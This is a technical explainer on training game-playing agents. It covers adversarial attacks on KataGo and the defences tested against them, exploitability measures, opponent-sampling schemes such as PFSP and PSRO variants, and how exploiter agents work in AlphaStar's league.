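In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of self-play games from positions that occur during the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker could win none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

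Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer networks and two other defences. In one, the defender and the attacker trained in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was at fault. The results for all the defences, each against an attacker trained to beat it, were:

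| Defender | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks in this table are all variants of the ring attack, which human players can easily learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 positions per move. The May 2024 network is the newest they tested, so later versions may be more resistant.

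Because changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent whose only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. This remains a hypothesis because they did not train a comparable Go program without self-play.

The nine-round experiment shows why old attackers are a poor final test of a defender. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move. The defence still had some value, because the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

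A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker's own training may have stalled. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against its defender. The last attacker also beat those three defenders, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in local optima.

### Computing exploitability exactly

An exact calculation avoids this doubt, but it has to cover every situation that can arise. This makes it infeasible for Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast programs for five smaller games, including Dark Hex, liar's dice and a hidden-move version of tic-tac-toe. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. One exact calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds, which is less computation than training an attacker. Rudolph and colleagues used these calculations to compare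 learning algorithms, because head-to-head results can mislead in games where strategies beat each other in cycles.

Papers use different scales. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is twice the exploitability defined above. NashConv can also be used for other games, but it is zero at every equilibrium, including poor ones such as both players choosing Hare in a stag hunt. Detecting a poor equilibrium requires comparing rewards across runs or with a known better outcome.

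### Comparing whole populations

Some methods produce a pool of agents instead of one. Balduzzi and colleagues compare two pools, P and Q, by treating the choice of agent as a game in its own right. Let A be the table of average results when each agent in P plays each agent in Q, and let p and q be the mixtures that the two sides choose at a Nash equilibrium of this game. The relative population performance is

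v(P, Q) = pᵀAq = Σ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ qⱼ

Suppose P contains rock and paper, and Q contains paper and scissors. P's results are:

| Agent in P | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 0 | −1 |

At the equilibrium, P plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3, while Q plays paper 2/3 of the time and scissors 1/3. This gives v = −1/3, so Q is the stronger pool. If P adds scissors, its best mixture becomes 1/3 rock and 2/3 scissors, and v rises to +1/3. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding agents to a pool never lowers its performance against any other pool. Vinyals and colleagues used a version of this measure based on win rates, in which 50% means equal strength, to compare leagues with and without exploiters.

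A pool that scores well against another pool can still be exploited by policies outside both. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) shows that enlarging a pool can make its equilibrium mixture more exploitable. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool holds a single policy that plays rock and paper equally often, with an exploitability of 0.5. If the pool gains an agent that always plays paper, that agent beats the old policy, so the pool's equilibrium becomes to play paper every time. Scissors always beats paper, so the exploitability doubles to 1.

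The same kind of calculation can test for cycling. Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture over all the players saved up to each point in AlphaStar's training. Most of the weight went to recent players. One player entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer agents dominated it. In a cycling run, old players would keep or regain their weight. However, the test can miss a cycle if the pool contains only part of it. In a pool of only rock and paper, for example, paper looks like a clear improvement until scissors is added.

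### Matching symptoms to causes

Starting with the saved copies makes sense because those games take little compute. New training runs are needed only if the cause remains unclear. More than one cause can be present. For example, a network that has lost plasticity may also be unable to repair a weakness that an attacker has just exposed.

| Kind of stall | Typical symptoms | Test that helps to confirm it | What can mislead |
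|---|---|---|---|
| Poor equilibrium | Rewards are flat, and no agent gains by changing its policy alone | Train with new seeds and compare the rewards each run reaches | Every run may reach the same poor equilibrium |
| Cycling | The agent beats recent versions but loses to some older ones | Play all saved versions against each other and look for loops | Too few games can make an old version look stronger than it is |
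| Unexposed weakness | The agent beats all saved versions but loses to a held-out opponent or a new attacker | Check whether weaker players can beat the attacker | A failed attack may only mean that the attacker stalled |
| Lost plasticity | The agent keeps losing to a new opponent and barely improves; many units may be dormant | Train a new network on the same games and see whether it learns more | A new network may also do better because it starts in another basin of attraction |

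## Choosing whom the learner plays against

When policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a learner needs to train against saved copies of its earlier policies as well as its latest one. The designer must then decide how often the learner plays against each copy.

Fictitious self-play trains each new policy against all the previous ones equally. The theorem that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games applies to the uniform mixture of all its policies, not to the newest one, and the convergence can be slow. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first policy always plays rock, and the learner keeps its current move whenever another is equally good. It then adds 3 policies that always play paper, 6 that play scissors, 9 that play rock and 12 that play paper. Each of these policies loses every game to an opponent that always plays the move that beats it. The uniform mixture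 of all 31 policies plays rock 10/31 of the time, paper 15/31 and scissors 6/31, and the best response to it still earns 5/31, or about 0.16, points per game. To benefit from the theorem, a developer has to keep the whole pool and draw a policy from it at random before each game.

Vinyals and colleagues point out that fictitious self-play also wastes many games on opponents the learner already defeats almost every time. If the learner almost always beats 90 of 100 saved players, 90% of its training games teach it very little.

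### Prioritising difficult opponents

Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which AlphaStar uses, chooses a saved opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is the learner's current chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The default weighting, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger p makes this preference stronger. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the learner's own level.

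Suppose the learner beats three saved players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games.

| Learner's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x)^p, p = 1 | (1 − x)^p, p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

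The default weighting matters most when a learner that does well otherwise loses to one rare strategy. Suppose the learner beats 99 saved players 90% of the time and the hundredth only 5% of the time. Uniform sampling gives the hundredth player 1% of the games, so losing to it barely lowers the learner's average win rate. With p = 2, that player gets 48% of the games until the learner improves against it. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation of maximising the worst result instead of the average.

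The default weighting can also waste games, because it gives the highest weight to an opponent that always wins, and the learner may learn nothing from playing it. The weighting x(1 − x) gives such an opponent no games. AlphaStar uses this second weighting for main agents that are struggling and for some of its exploiters. Both weightings depend on accurate win rates. Both give zero weight to a player that the learner seems to beat every time, so if the learner later forgets how to beat that player, training games alone will not reveal it. AlphaStar therefore runs extra evaluation games throughout training.

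Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in their simplified set-up:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Prioritising difficult opponents (PFSP) added 130 Elo points to fictitious self-play but hardly changed how much the agents forgot. Replacing half of the PFSP games with self-play added another 267 points, probably because the current policy is harder to beat than most saved ones. The mix would win only about 51% of games against pure self-play, but its lowest win rate against earlier versions was far higher. In this test, self-play accounted for most of the agents' strength, and playing saved copies kept them from losing to their earlier versions. The test was short, so it may understate how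 much forgetting would weaken agents in a longer run.

### Policy-space response oracles

PFSP uses only the learner's results against each opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, also uses the opponents' results against one another. In each iteration, PSRO plays all the policies in the pool against each other and records their average results in a payoff table. It then computes a mixture of the policies from that table, usually a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's only choice is which policy to use. It trains a new policy as a best response to the mixture, drawing an opponent from it at the start of each game, and adds the new policy to the pool.

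A game from McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, shows how this works. It is rock-paper-scissors with an extra move that wins 0.4 points from each of the others. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Extra | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the pool starts with rock alone, PSRO proceeds as follows:

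| Round | Pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Extra | 0.4 |
| 4 | All four | Extra | Nothing better than extra | 0 |

PSRO stops when no new policy can beat the mixture. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this happens once the pool has three policies, whereas fictitious self-play still had an exploitability of 0.16 after 31 policies.

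Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the repeated best responses of simple self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. With the equilibrium mixture and exact best responses, PSRO becomes the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. In the worst case, it must first add every strategy in the game, as it did here.

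Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, which weakens this guarantee. Training only against the equilibrium mixture also gives the new policy no practice in situations that this mixture does not produce. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability of being chosen.

### A fresh network or an earlier policy

Each round of PSRO trains a new best response, and the designer must choose the network's initial weights. A fresh network has full plasticity and carries over no flawed behaviour from earlier rounds, but Lanctot and colleagues note that it may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour of the game every round.

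Starting from an earlier policy avoids this problem, and Balduzzi and colleagues write their versions of the algorithm this way. However, the new policy may inherit the old one's weaknesses, such as the ground fighter's neglect of aircraft. As a compromise, AlphaStar resets its exploiters to the supervised agent, which has learned the basics of the game but none of the habits acquired in the league.

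Sharing one network across the pool is another way to carry skills over. NeuPL does this by giving the network an extra input that describes the mixture it should respond to. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares NeuPL with PSRO using separate policies in Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes at the same time. The measure was population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool can achieve. With equilibrium mixtures, it was 0.58 for separate policies and 0.34 for a shared network after 19 million steps, and 0.19 and 0.14 after 154 million. Sharing also helped with the three other kinds of mixture tested. The gap was widest early on, as one would expect if the main benefit is not having to relearn the basics.

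Training several fresh responses to the same mixture seems to help less. McAleer and colleagues tried this, hoping that random differences between runs would make the pool more varied, but it did only slightly better than ordinary PSRO. However, some of their tests used exact best responses, which can differ little between runs.

A much smaller reset may be worthwhile in either case. The optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes, often keeps a record of earlier gradients. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that clearing this record at the start of each round generally improved results. They add that most open-source implementations carry it over between rounds.

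### Making the rounds faster

PSRO is slow partly because each round must finish before the next can start. Pipeline PSRO lets several workers train at once. The lowest worker trains against a fixed pool, as in ordinary PSRO. Each higher worker trains against the equilibrium mixture of that pool and the unfinished policies of all the workers below it. When the lowest worker stops improving, its policy joins the fixed pool, and the next worker, already partly trained, takes its place.

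McAleer and colleagues prove that this keeps PSRO's guarantee, because a policy joins the pool only after training against a fixed mixture. In an earlier parallel method from Lanctot and colleagues, all levels keep changing, so a small change at a low level disturbs every level above it. In McAleer and colleagues' tests on random games, that method almost never converged unless they gradually lowered the learning rate.

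In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, Pipeline PSRO with three workers reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as three workers that all trained against the same mixture. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, Pipeline PSRO won 71% of games against the existing programs. Those programs were a weak test because they could not beat even intermediate human players.

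The payoff table can cost more than the training. If each of N players has M policies and each combination needs K games, adding one policy per player requires

(M^N − (M − 1)^N) × K

new games. Liu and colleagues give the example of four players with 10 policies each and 1,000 games per combination, which comes to about 3.4 million games in one round. They put the cost of training a best response at around 10,000 games. That seems low, since their own experiments used 200,000 or 300,000, but even then the table would cost more than ten times as much. With two players and the same numbers, it needs only 19,000 games.

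Liu and colleagues avoid these extra games by filling in a rough table from the results of training games. The results are partly out of date because the learner was still improving during those games, but they are good enough to identify a weak policy to discard. The method finds the policies that an equilibrium of the pool uses and sets them aside as the top cluster. It repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left, then drops the least-used policy from the last cluster. A policy with a poor average result can survive if it is the only one that beats a strong rival.

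Ordinary PSRO took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as the new method in the two-player games and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The new method also had lower exploitability in both two-player games.

### Choosing the next policy to add

A best response to the equilibrium mixture isn't always the most useful addition, because that mixture can be more exploitable than other mixtures of the same pool. If the pool contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is all paper, which has an exploitability of 1, while a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper has an exploitability of only 1/3. The payoff table can't show this difference because it contains no results against scissors.

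Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that chooses opponents using only the pool's payoff table, and for any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must first add all N. Some of these games have an equilibrium with a single strategy, and PSRO could reach it after adding at most three strategies, even with N = 100, if the rule had access to the whole game. No such rule is available in practice, but the result shows that the slowness comes from missing information.

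Their method, Global PSRO, tries to supply some of that information. In each round, it creates several mixtures of the pool, most of them at random, and trains one network to respond to all of them. Each response is a candidate for the pool. The method then trains opponents to estimate how exploitable the pool would be with each candidate added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained against that enlarged pool.

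All the methods in the comparison had the same number of steps, including the steps Global PSRO uses to evaluate candidates. After 154 million steps of 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO's population exploitability was 0.046, against 0.193 for PSRO with equilibrium mixtures and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. These figures are averages over four runs, estimated using trained opponents. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, ordinary PSRO did slightly better than Global PSRO. When Zhang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random, most of the advantage disappeared, so the gain comes mainly from the evaluation. Every method compared was a form of PSRO, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single well-tuned learner would have done as well.

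#### Mixtures designed by a language model

Another approach searches for better ways to compute the mixture. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. They started with code that gave all policies equal weight and asked the model to reduce exploitability. They tested each version on four small games and favoured the better ones as starting points for further changes.

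The search produced a complicated algorithm. Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found that some helped little or hurt on new games. They then built a simpler method, PM-PSRO, from the remaining core. It calculates each policy's payoff against the opponents' current mixture, subtracts the pool's average payoff, and adds the result to that policy's running total. If three policies have payoffs of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, their totals change by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Policies with positive totals then get weight in proportion to their totals, and the rest get none. PM-PSRO repeats this many times, more for larger pools, and PSRO uses the average of the resulting mixtures.

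After 100 rounds, PM-PSRO had lower exploitability than all five standard ways of choosing the mixture on 12 of 18 games, and it ranked in the top three on all 18. But Li and colleagues used games with fewer than 350,000 situations that a player can tell apart, and they computed exact best responses, so their results do not establish that the method keeps its advantage when reinforcement learning supplies noisy, imperfect responses. They also report only one run of the search.

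### How large and varied the pool must be

If the pool of past policies is too small, the learner can get stuck in a cycle. For example, a rock-paper-scissors learner that always trains against an equal mixture of its last two policies will play paper twice, scissors twice, rock twice, and then repeat. It can escape only if the pool contains enough of the cycle at once.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) use a spinning top as a general picture of how many policies a learner needs to play against. The top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents how many cycles exist among players of that skill. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in between, so cycles are most numerous among players of middling skill. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a wide class of games has this shape and tested how pool size affects learning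 in nine games. If the picture is right, a learner needs its largest pool of opponents partway through training, and a pool that covers the widest part of the top lets it improve past the cycles there.

Evidence from chess fits this picture. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used data from real play and found many cycles among players rated between 1300 and 1700, which it suggests may be one reason people get stuck at that level. It also tested a form of fictitious play with a fixed number of policies. The smallest pool that converged did not always match the size of the largest cluster of equally strong strategies, so measuring a game's clusters gives only a rough guide to pool size. Liu and colleagues found that about 30 policies worked well in Leduc poker and Goofspiel, but they expect other games to need their own tuning. Much smaller pools lost important strategies, and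 much larger ones spread the training games too thinly.

Size alone is not enough, because a hundred near-copies of rock are no more useful than one. Balduzzi and colleagues define a pool's effective diversity as

d = Σ max(A_ij, 0) · p_i · p_j

where A_ij is the average result of agent i against agent j, and p is an equilibrium mixture of the pool. The sum counts how much the pool's best agents beat one another. For rock, paper and scissors it includes three wins of 1 point, each with probability 1/9, so d = 1/3. Adding more copies of rock doesn't change this, and neither does adding an agent that loses in some new way. If one agent beats all the others, d is zero.

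To increase this diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the agents that it already beats or ties with. Training rock to beat paper instead would make it more like scissors, and the pool would lose variety. They tested the method, called rectified PSRO, in Colonel Blotto, where each player divides 10 coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. It outperformed ordinary PSRO, fictitious play and self-play, both in Blotto and in a similar game with continuous choices. In Blotto, however, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play once Balduzzi and colleagues counted all of its saved versions instead of only the last. Much of the apparent benefit of a more elaborate method can therefore come from keeping old copies.

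Rectified PSRO can also miss the best strategy. In the four-move game above, it finds rock, paper and scissors and then stops. It trains rock against an equal mixture of rock and scissors, and the best response to that is rock itself, which earns 0.5, while the extra move earns only 0.4. Training paper and scissors likewise adds no new move. McAleer and colleagues use this example to prove that the method does not always reach an equilibrium.

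Other methods directly reward a new policy for acting differently from the policies in the pool. In Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel experiment, adding such a reward to PSRO made the pool more exploitable after 19 million steps with all four kinds of mixture. After 154 million steps, the reward had helped with three of the four, though two of the four differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Rewarding variety therefore seems to weaken the pool at first, and any benefit comes later.

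### Training against many learners at once

A pool can also consist of opponents that are still learning. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained one main policy against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against the main policy and training the main policy against all the opponents. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main policy. They then froze the main policy and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the main policy had trained.

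In laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a self-play policy, and almost twice as many to outperform a policy trained with 80 opponents. The benefit per opponent shrank as the number of opponents grew from 20 to 80, and attackers that kept training eventually beat these policies too, on average. Against self-play policies, the attackers' average results got worse after 20 million steps. Self-play policies were less predictable but not always weaker, because some were robust and others were not.

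In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other must work it out. Training against two opponents gave as much protection as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a few. They could attack the self-play policies only after adding a channel that let the players send each other meaningless signals, so the game may not be representative.

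Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as many steps as training the main policy alone. In laser tag, training the defender with 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps and made the attacker's job roughly twice as long. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile if the defender has far more computing power than likely attackers, or can limit how many games an attacker plays against the policy. They also argue that extra self-play usually doesn't help once a policy has converged, so a developer may have no better use for spare computing power. They suggest that fewer opponents might give the same protection if they were trained to differ from one another, since the opponents in their experiments differed only in their random starting weights.

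## AlphaStar's league: adding exploiters and resetting them

AlphaStar's developers had already trained a more varied set of opponents in 2019. They gave the learning agents in their league different roles and opponents, and regularly reset some of the agents to their starting weights.

DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong enough players. It compares exploiters to friends who help someone improve at StarCraft by practising particular strategies against them. The friends don't have to beat every possible opponent, because their job is to expose the learner's flaws.

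### What the agents learn from people

Before AlphaStar's agents play one another, they learn to imitate human games. Vinyals and colleagues trained them on 971,000 replays (recorded games) by players in the top 22% of the ranking. At each step of a replay, the network receives what the player could see and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training raises the probability of the action the player took.

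StarCraft II players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with different units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues produced the supervised agents by training one network for each race, then training it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. In matches between two Protoss players, this further training raised the network's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" program from 87% to 96%.

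Each network also takes an input, z, which summarises one human player's strategy in one game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point. A single network can therefore play many strategies, depending on z. During imitation, Vinyals and colleagues set z to zero in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy.

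Each agent then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The KL penalty helps keep this stage from narrowing the agents' play to whatever wins soonest. The main agents also play some games with a z taken at random from the human data, and earn extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it.

One pseudo-reward uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose z lists a Gateway, an Assimilator, a Cybernetics Core and a Stargate, the Protoss building that produces aircraft. If the agent builds a Robotics Facility instead of the Stargate, the edit distance is 1. The other counts the differences between the units, buildings and upgrades in z and those in the agent's game. Each pseudo-reward is active 25% of the time. So an agent that wins mostly with ground armies still has a reason to practise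 building aircraft.

These rewards do not guarantee that the agent completes the whole plan. Huang, Wu and colleagues reimplemented AlphaStar on a smaller scale in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They found that agents following unfamiliar strategies tended to collect the edit-distance reward by building the common units and skipping the critical ones. They trained exploiters with this reward on six unusual build orders, and none learned to complete its whole sequence.

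### Twelve learners in three roles

The league trained 12 agents at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all starting from that race's supervised agent. A coordinating program estimated how often each player beat the others, assigned the matches and carried out the resets. The league also regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as new players, and had created almost 900 by the end.

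| Role | Learners | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all saved players; 15% forgotten main players and saved main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Continues; it never resets |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their saved copies while the current ones are too strong | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always returns to the supervised agent |
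| League exploiter | 6 | PFSP against all saved players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Returns to the supervised agent with probability 25%; otherwise continues |

All three roles use the same network design and train to win their games. Exploiters get no special reward for finding a weakness, and they specialise because of the opponents they play. Huang and colleagues add that AlphaStar's exploiters train without z, so only the main agents practise prescribed human strategies.

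For a main agent, self-play means games against the latest main agents of all three races. The 15% share is meant to fix weaknesses, so it goes to older main players that the agent can no longer beat and saved main exploiters that still beat it. If there are no such opponents, those games become self-play. The mix is then half self-play and half PFSP, which was the best of the four mixtures that Vinyals and colleagues tested.

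The paper does not define "forgotten" or "strong" precisely, so anyone who rebuilds the league has to choose thresholds. For example, *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, from the open-source reinforcement learning library DI-engine, first looks for a saved main exploiter against which the main agent's win rate is below a threshold (30%, according to a comment). If it finds none, it looks for older main players that the main agent no longer beats reliably.

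AlphaStar's learners processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours and 4 billion took about 22. Each main exploiter therefore restarted roughly once a day, or sooner if it succeeded. A league exploiter goes through four saves per reset on average, which takes about 44 hours if each save comes at the time limit. About one in ten goes through eight saves without a reset, which takes more than three days at that pace.

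The time limits probably triggered most of the saves. At full speed, they alone would have produced about 1,000 saved players in 44 days, slightly more than the league created. The pattern is clearer in Huang and colleagues' league, which used the same 70% thresholds but time limits one tenth as long. Its main exploiter produced 113 saved copies in a run where the time limit alone would have produced about 110. If AlphaStar's exploiters behaved similarly, they usually reset because they ran out of time rather than because they succeeded.

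### One main exploiter from reset to reset

For example, suppose the main agents rarely build detectors, which reveal invisible enemies. They would then be vulnerable to Dark Templars, which are invisible Protoss soldiers.

When the Protoss main exploiter is reset to the supervised agent late in training, it has almost no chance against the current main agents. The Protoss supervised agent was rated 3,607 on Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking service, and the final Protoss agent was rated 6,275. Under Battle.net's rating formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in a million. The formula may be unreliable for such a large gap, but the exploiter would learn very little from these games.

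The exploiter therefore starts by playing older copies of the main agents, and is more likely to face those near its own level. With the x(1 − x) weighting, a copy that the exploiter beats 45% of the time is about 13 times as likely to be chosen as one it beats 2% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues write that the exploiter uses these easier opponents "half of the time, and if" its chance of winning is below 20%. It is unclear whether both conditions must hold. DI-engine's code uses only the win-rate condition.

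The supervised agent can build every unit in the game, so the exploiter sometimes tries Dark Templars. These attacks often beat old copies that lack detectors, and the policy gradient makes the attacks more likely. As the exploiter improves, it can beat newer copies. Once it wins at least 20% of its games against the current main agents, it wins often enough to learn by playing them directly. It can remain poor at everything else, because the attack ends most games before other skills matter.

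The main agents train only against one another and against saved players, so they do not learn from the exploiter's practice games and do not yet repair the weakness. When the exploiter wins more than 70% of games against all three main agents, the league saves a copy of it and resets the exploiter's weights to those of the supervised agent. The main agents' training then includes the saved copy and its attack.

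PFSP then makes the saved exploiter a frequent opponent. Suppose a main agent beats each of 300 other saved players 90% of the time but beats the new exploiter only 25% of the time. With the (1 − x)² weighting, which DI-engine uses, the exploiter gets about 16% of the PFSP games, or 8% of all the agent's games. If it is the only saved exploiter that the agent struggles against, it also gets the 15% share for repairs. The main agent then plays about 23% of its games against this one player, compared with 0.3% under uniform sampling.

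As the main agent learns to build detectors, it wins more games against the saved copy, and the league assigns fewer of them. The copy stays in the league, so if the agent later stops building detectors, its win rate against the copy falls and the league matches them often again.

Meanwhile, the exploiter has started again from the supervised agent. It can try Dark Templars again, but the attack now wins less often, so other strategies have a better chance of developing. If it finds nothing within 4 billion steps, the league still saves a copy and resets the learner. The main agents beat that copy easily and seldom play it, so a failed search mainly wastes about a day of one learner's computing time.

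### Why exploiters return to the supervised agent

An exploiter that started from random weights would probably be reset before it learned to play the game at all. A main exploiter has at most 4 billion steps between resets. In the simplified set-up, an agent that learned without human data reached only 149 Elo points after 10 billion steps, while the game's built-in "very easy" program scored 418.

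More time might not solve the problem, because some strategies work only when complete. In a 2020 thesis, DeepMind's David Choi, one of AlphaStar's lead developers, gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can raid an opponent who lacks suitable defences. To use it, a player must scout the opponent, put up several buildings in order, produce the aircraft, research the technology that makes it invisible, and then attack and retreat at the right moments. Choi argues that trying the plan with any component missing is worse than not trying it, so small improvements do not lead to it. The supervised agent starts with rough versions of many such plans because people have already found them.

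Training a successful exploiter further without resetting it would avoid the relearning, but its policy has narrowed to one kind of attack. Once the main agents learn to stop that attack, the exploiter, like any learner that has stopped trying alternatives, has trouble finding a better one. Resetting it to the supervised agent makes it likely to try other attacks again. A copy of the current main agent would be a much stronger starting point, but the exploiter would then begin with the main agent's tendencies.

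Vinyals and colleagues did not compare these starting points, and later developers have made different choices. Huang and colleagues reset some exploiters to the current main agent to refine its strongest strategies, and others to the supervised agent to practise strategies the main agent had neglected. They also report that *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used several starting networks, each based on different human replays.

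Starting from the supervised agent has a drawback, because the league then searches most thoroughly near human play. Exploiters return to that agent after every reset, and the KL penalty discourages them from moving far from it. They could easily miss a weakness that no human strategy comes close to exploiting. Even so, the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, quoted by DeepMind, found AlphaStar's strategies and style "entirely its own". The method also needs many human games, and Vinyals and colleagues say that their imitation step suits only tasks for which such a collection exists.

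### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues trained three versions of the league in their simplified set-up, which used one map and only Protoss players:

| League | Main agent's Elo | Population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The 284-point difference between the first and last rows means that the main agent from the full league would win about 84% of games against the one trained without exploiters, if Elo predicts their results correctly. Main exploiters accounted for 153 of those points and league exploiters for the other 131, so each role seems to have contributed something that the other did not.

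The rise in population performance is harder to interpret because adding agents to a pool can never lower this score. It would probably have risen somewhat even if the main agents had learned nothing from the exploiters. The Elo scores are more useful here because they measure only the main agents.

The Elo test may still favour leagues with exploiters. Its test opponents included the first 20 main exploiters and the first 20 league exploiters saved by the full Protoss league, along with the agents that follow hand-picked strategies. Only the main agents from leagues with exploiters had trained against exploiters before the test, so part of the 284 points may reflect familiarity with this kind of opponent.

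The exploiters did try different strategies. Vinyals and colleagues plotted how many of each unit the Protoss agents built over the 44 days. Unlike the main agents, the exploiters moved rapidly between combinations of units. However, building different units does not show that an exploiter has found a weakness.

The match results show more directly how specialised the exploiters were. Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, groups of three saved players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone, a ratio of 15,000 to 1. Exploiters made up most of the saved players, but given how often each role saved a copy, groups with an exploiter should outnumber groups without one by only roughly 40 to 1. Newer main agents also consistently beat older main agents and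 exploiters. The exploiters appear to have cycled through strategies that beat one another, while the main agents learned to handle all of them.

#### When exploiters stop winning

The main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, and the main agents' improving results against the held-out strategies support this interpretation. But the exploiters would also do worse if they could no longer find the main agents' remaining weaknesses.

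Huang and colleagues favour this second explanation. In their 10-day reimplementation of AlphaStar, the exploiters gradually lost their advantage over the main agent. They suggest that free exploration from the supervised agent becomes less effective as the main agent gets stronger. AlphaStar's reset rule could add to the problem, because every main exploiter starts from the same level and has the same 4 billion steps while the main agent keeps improving.

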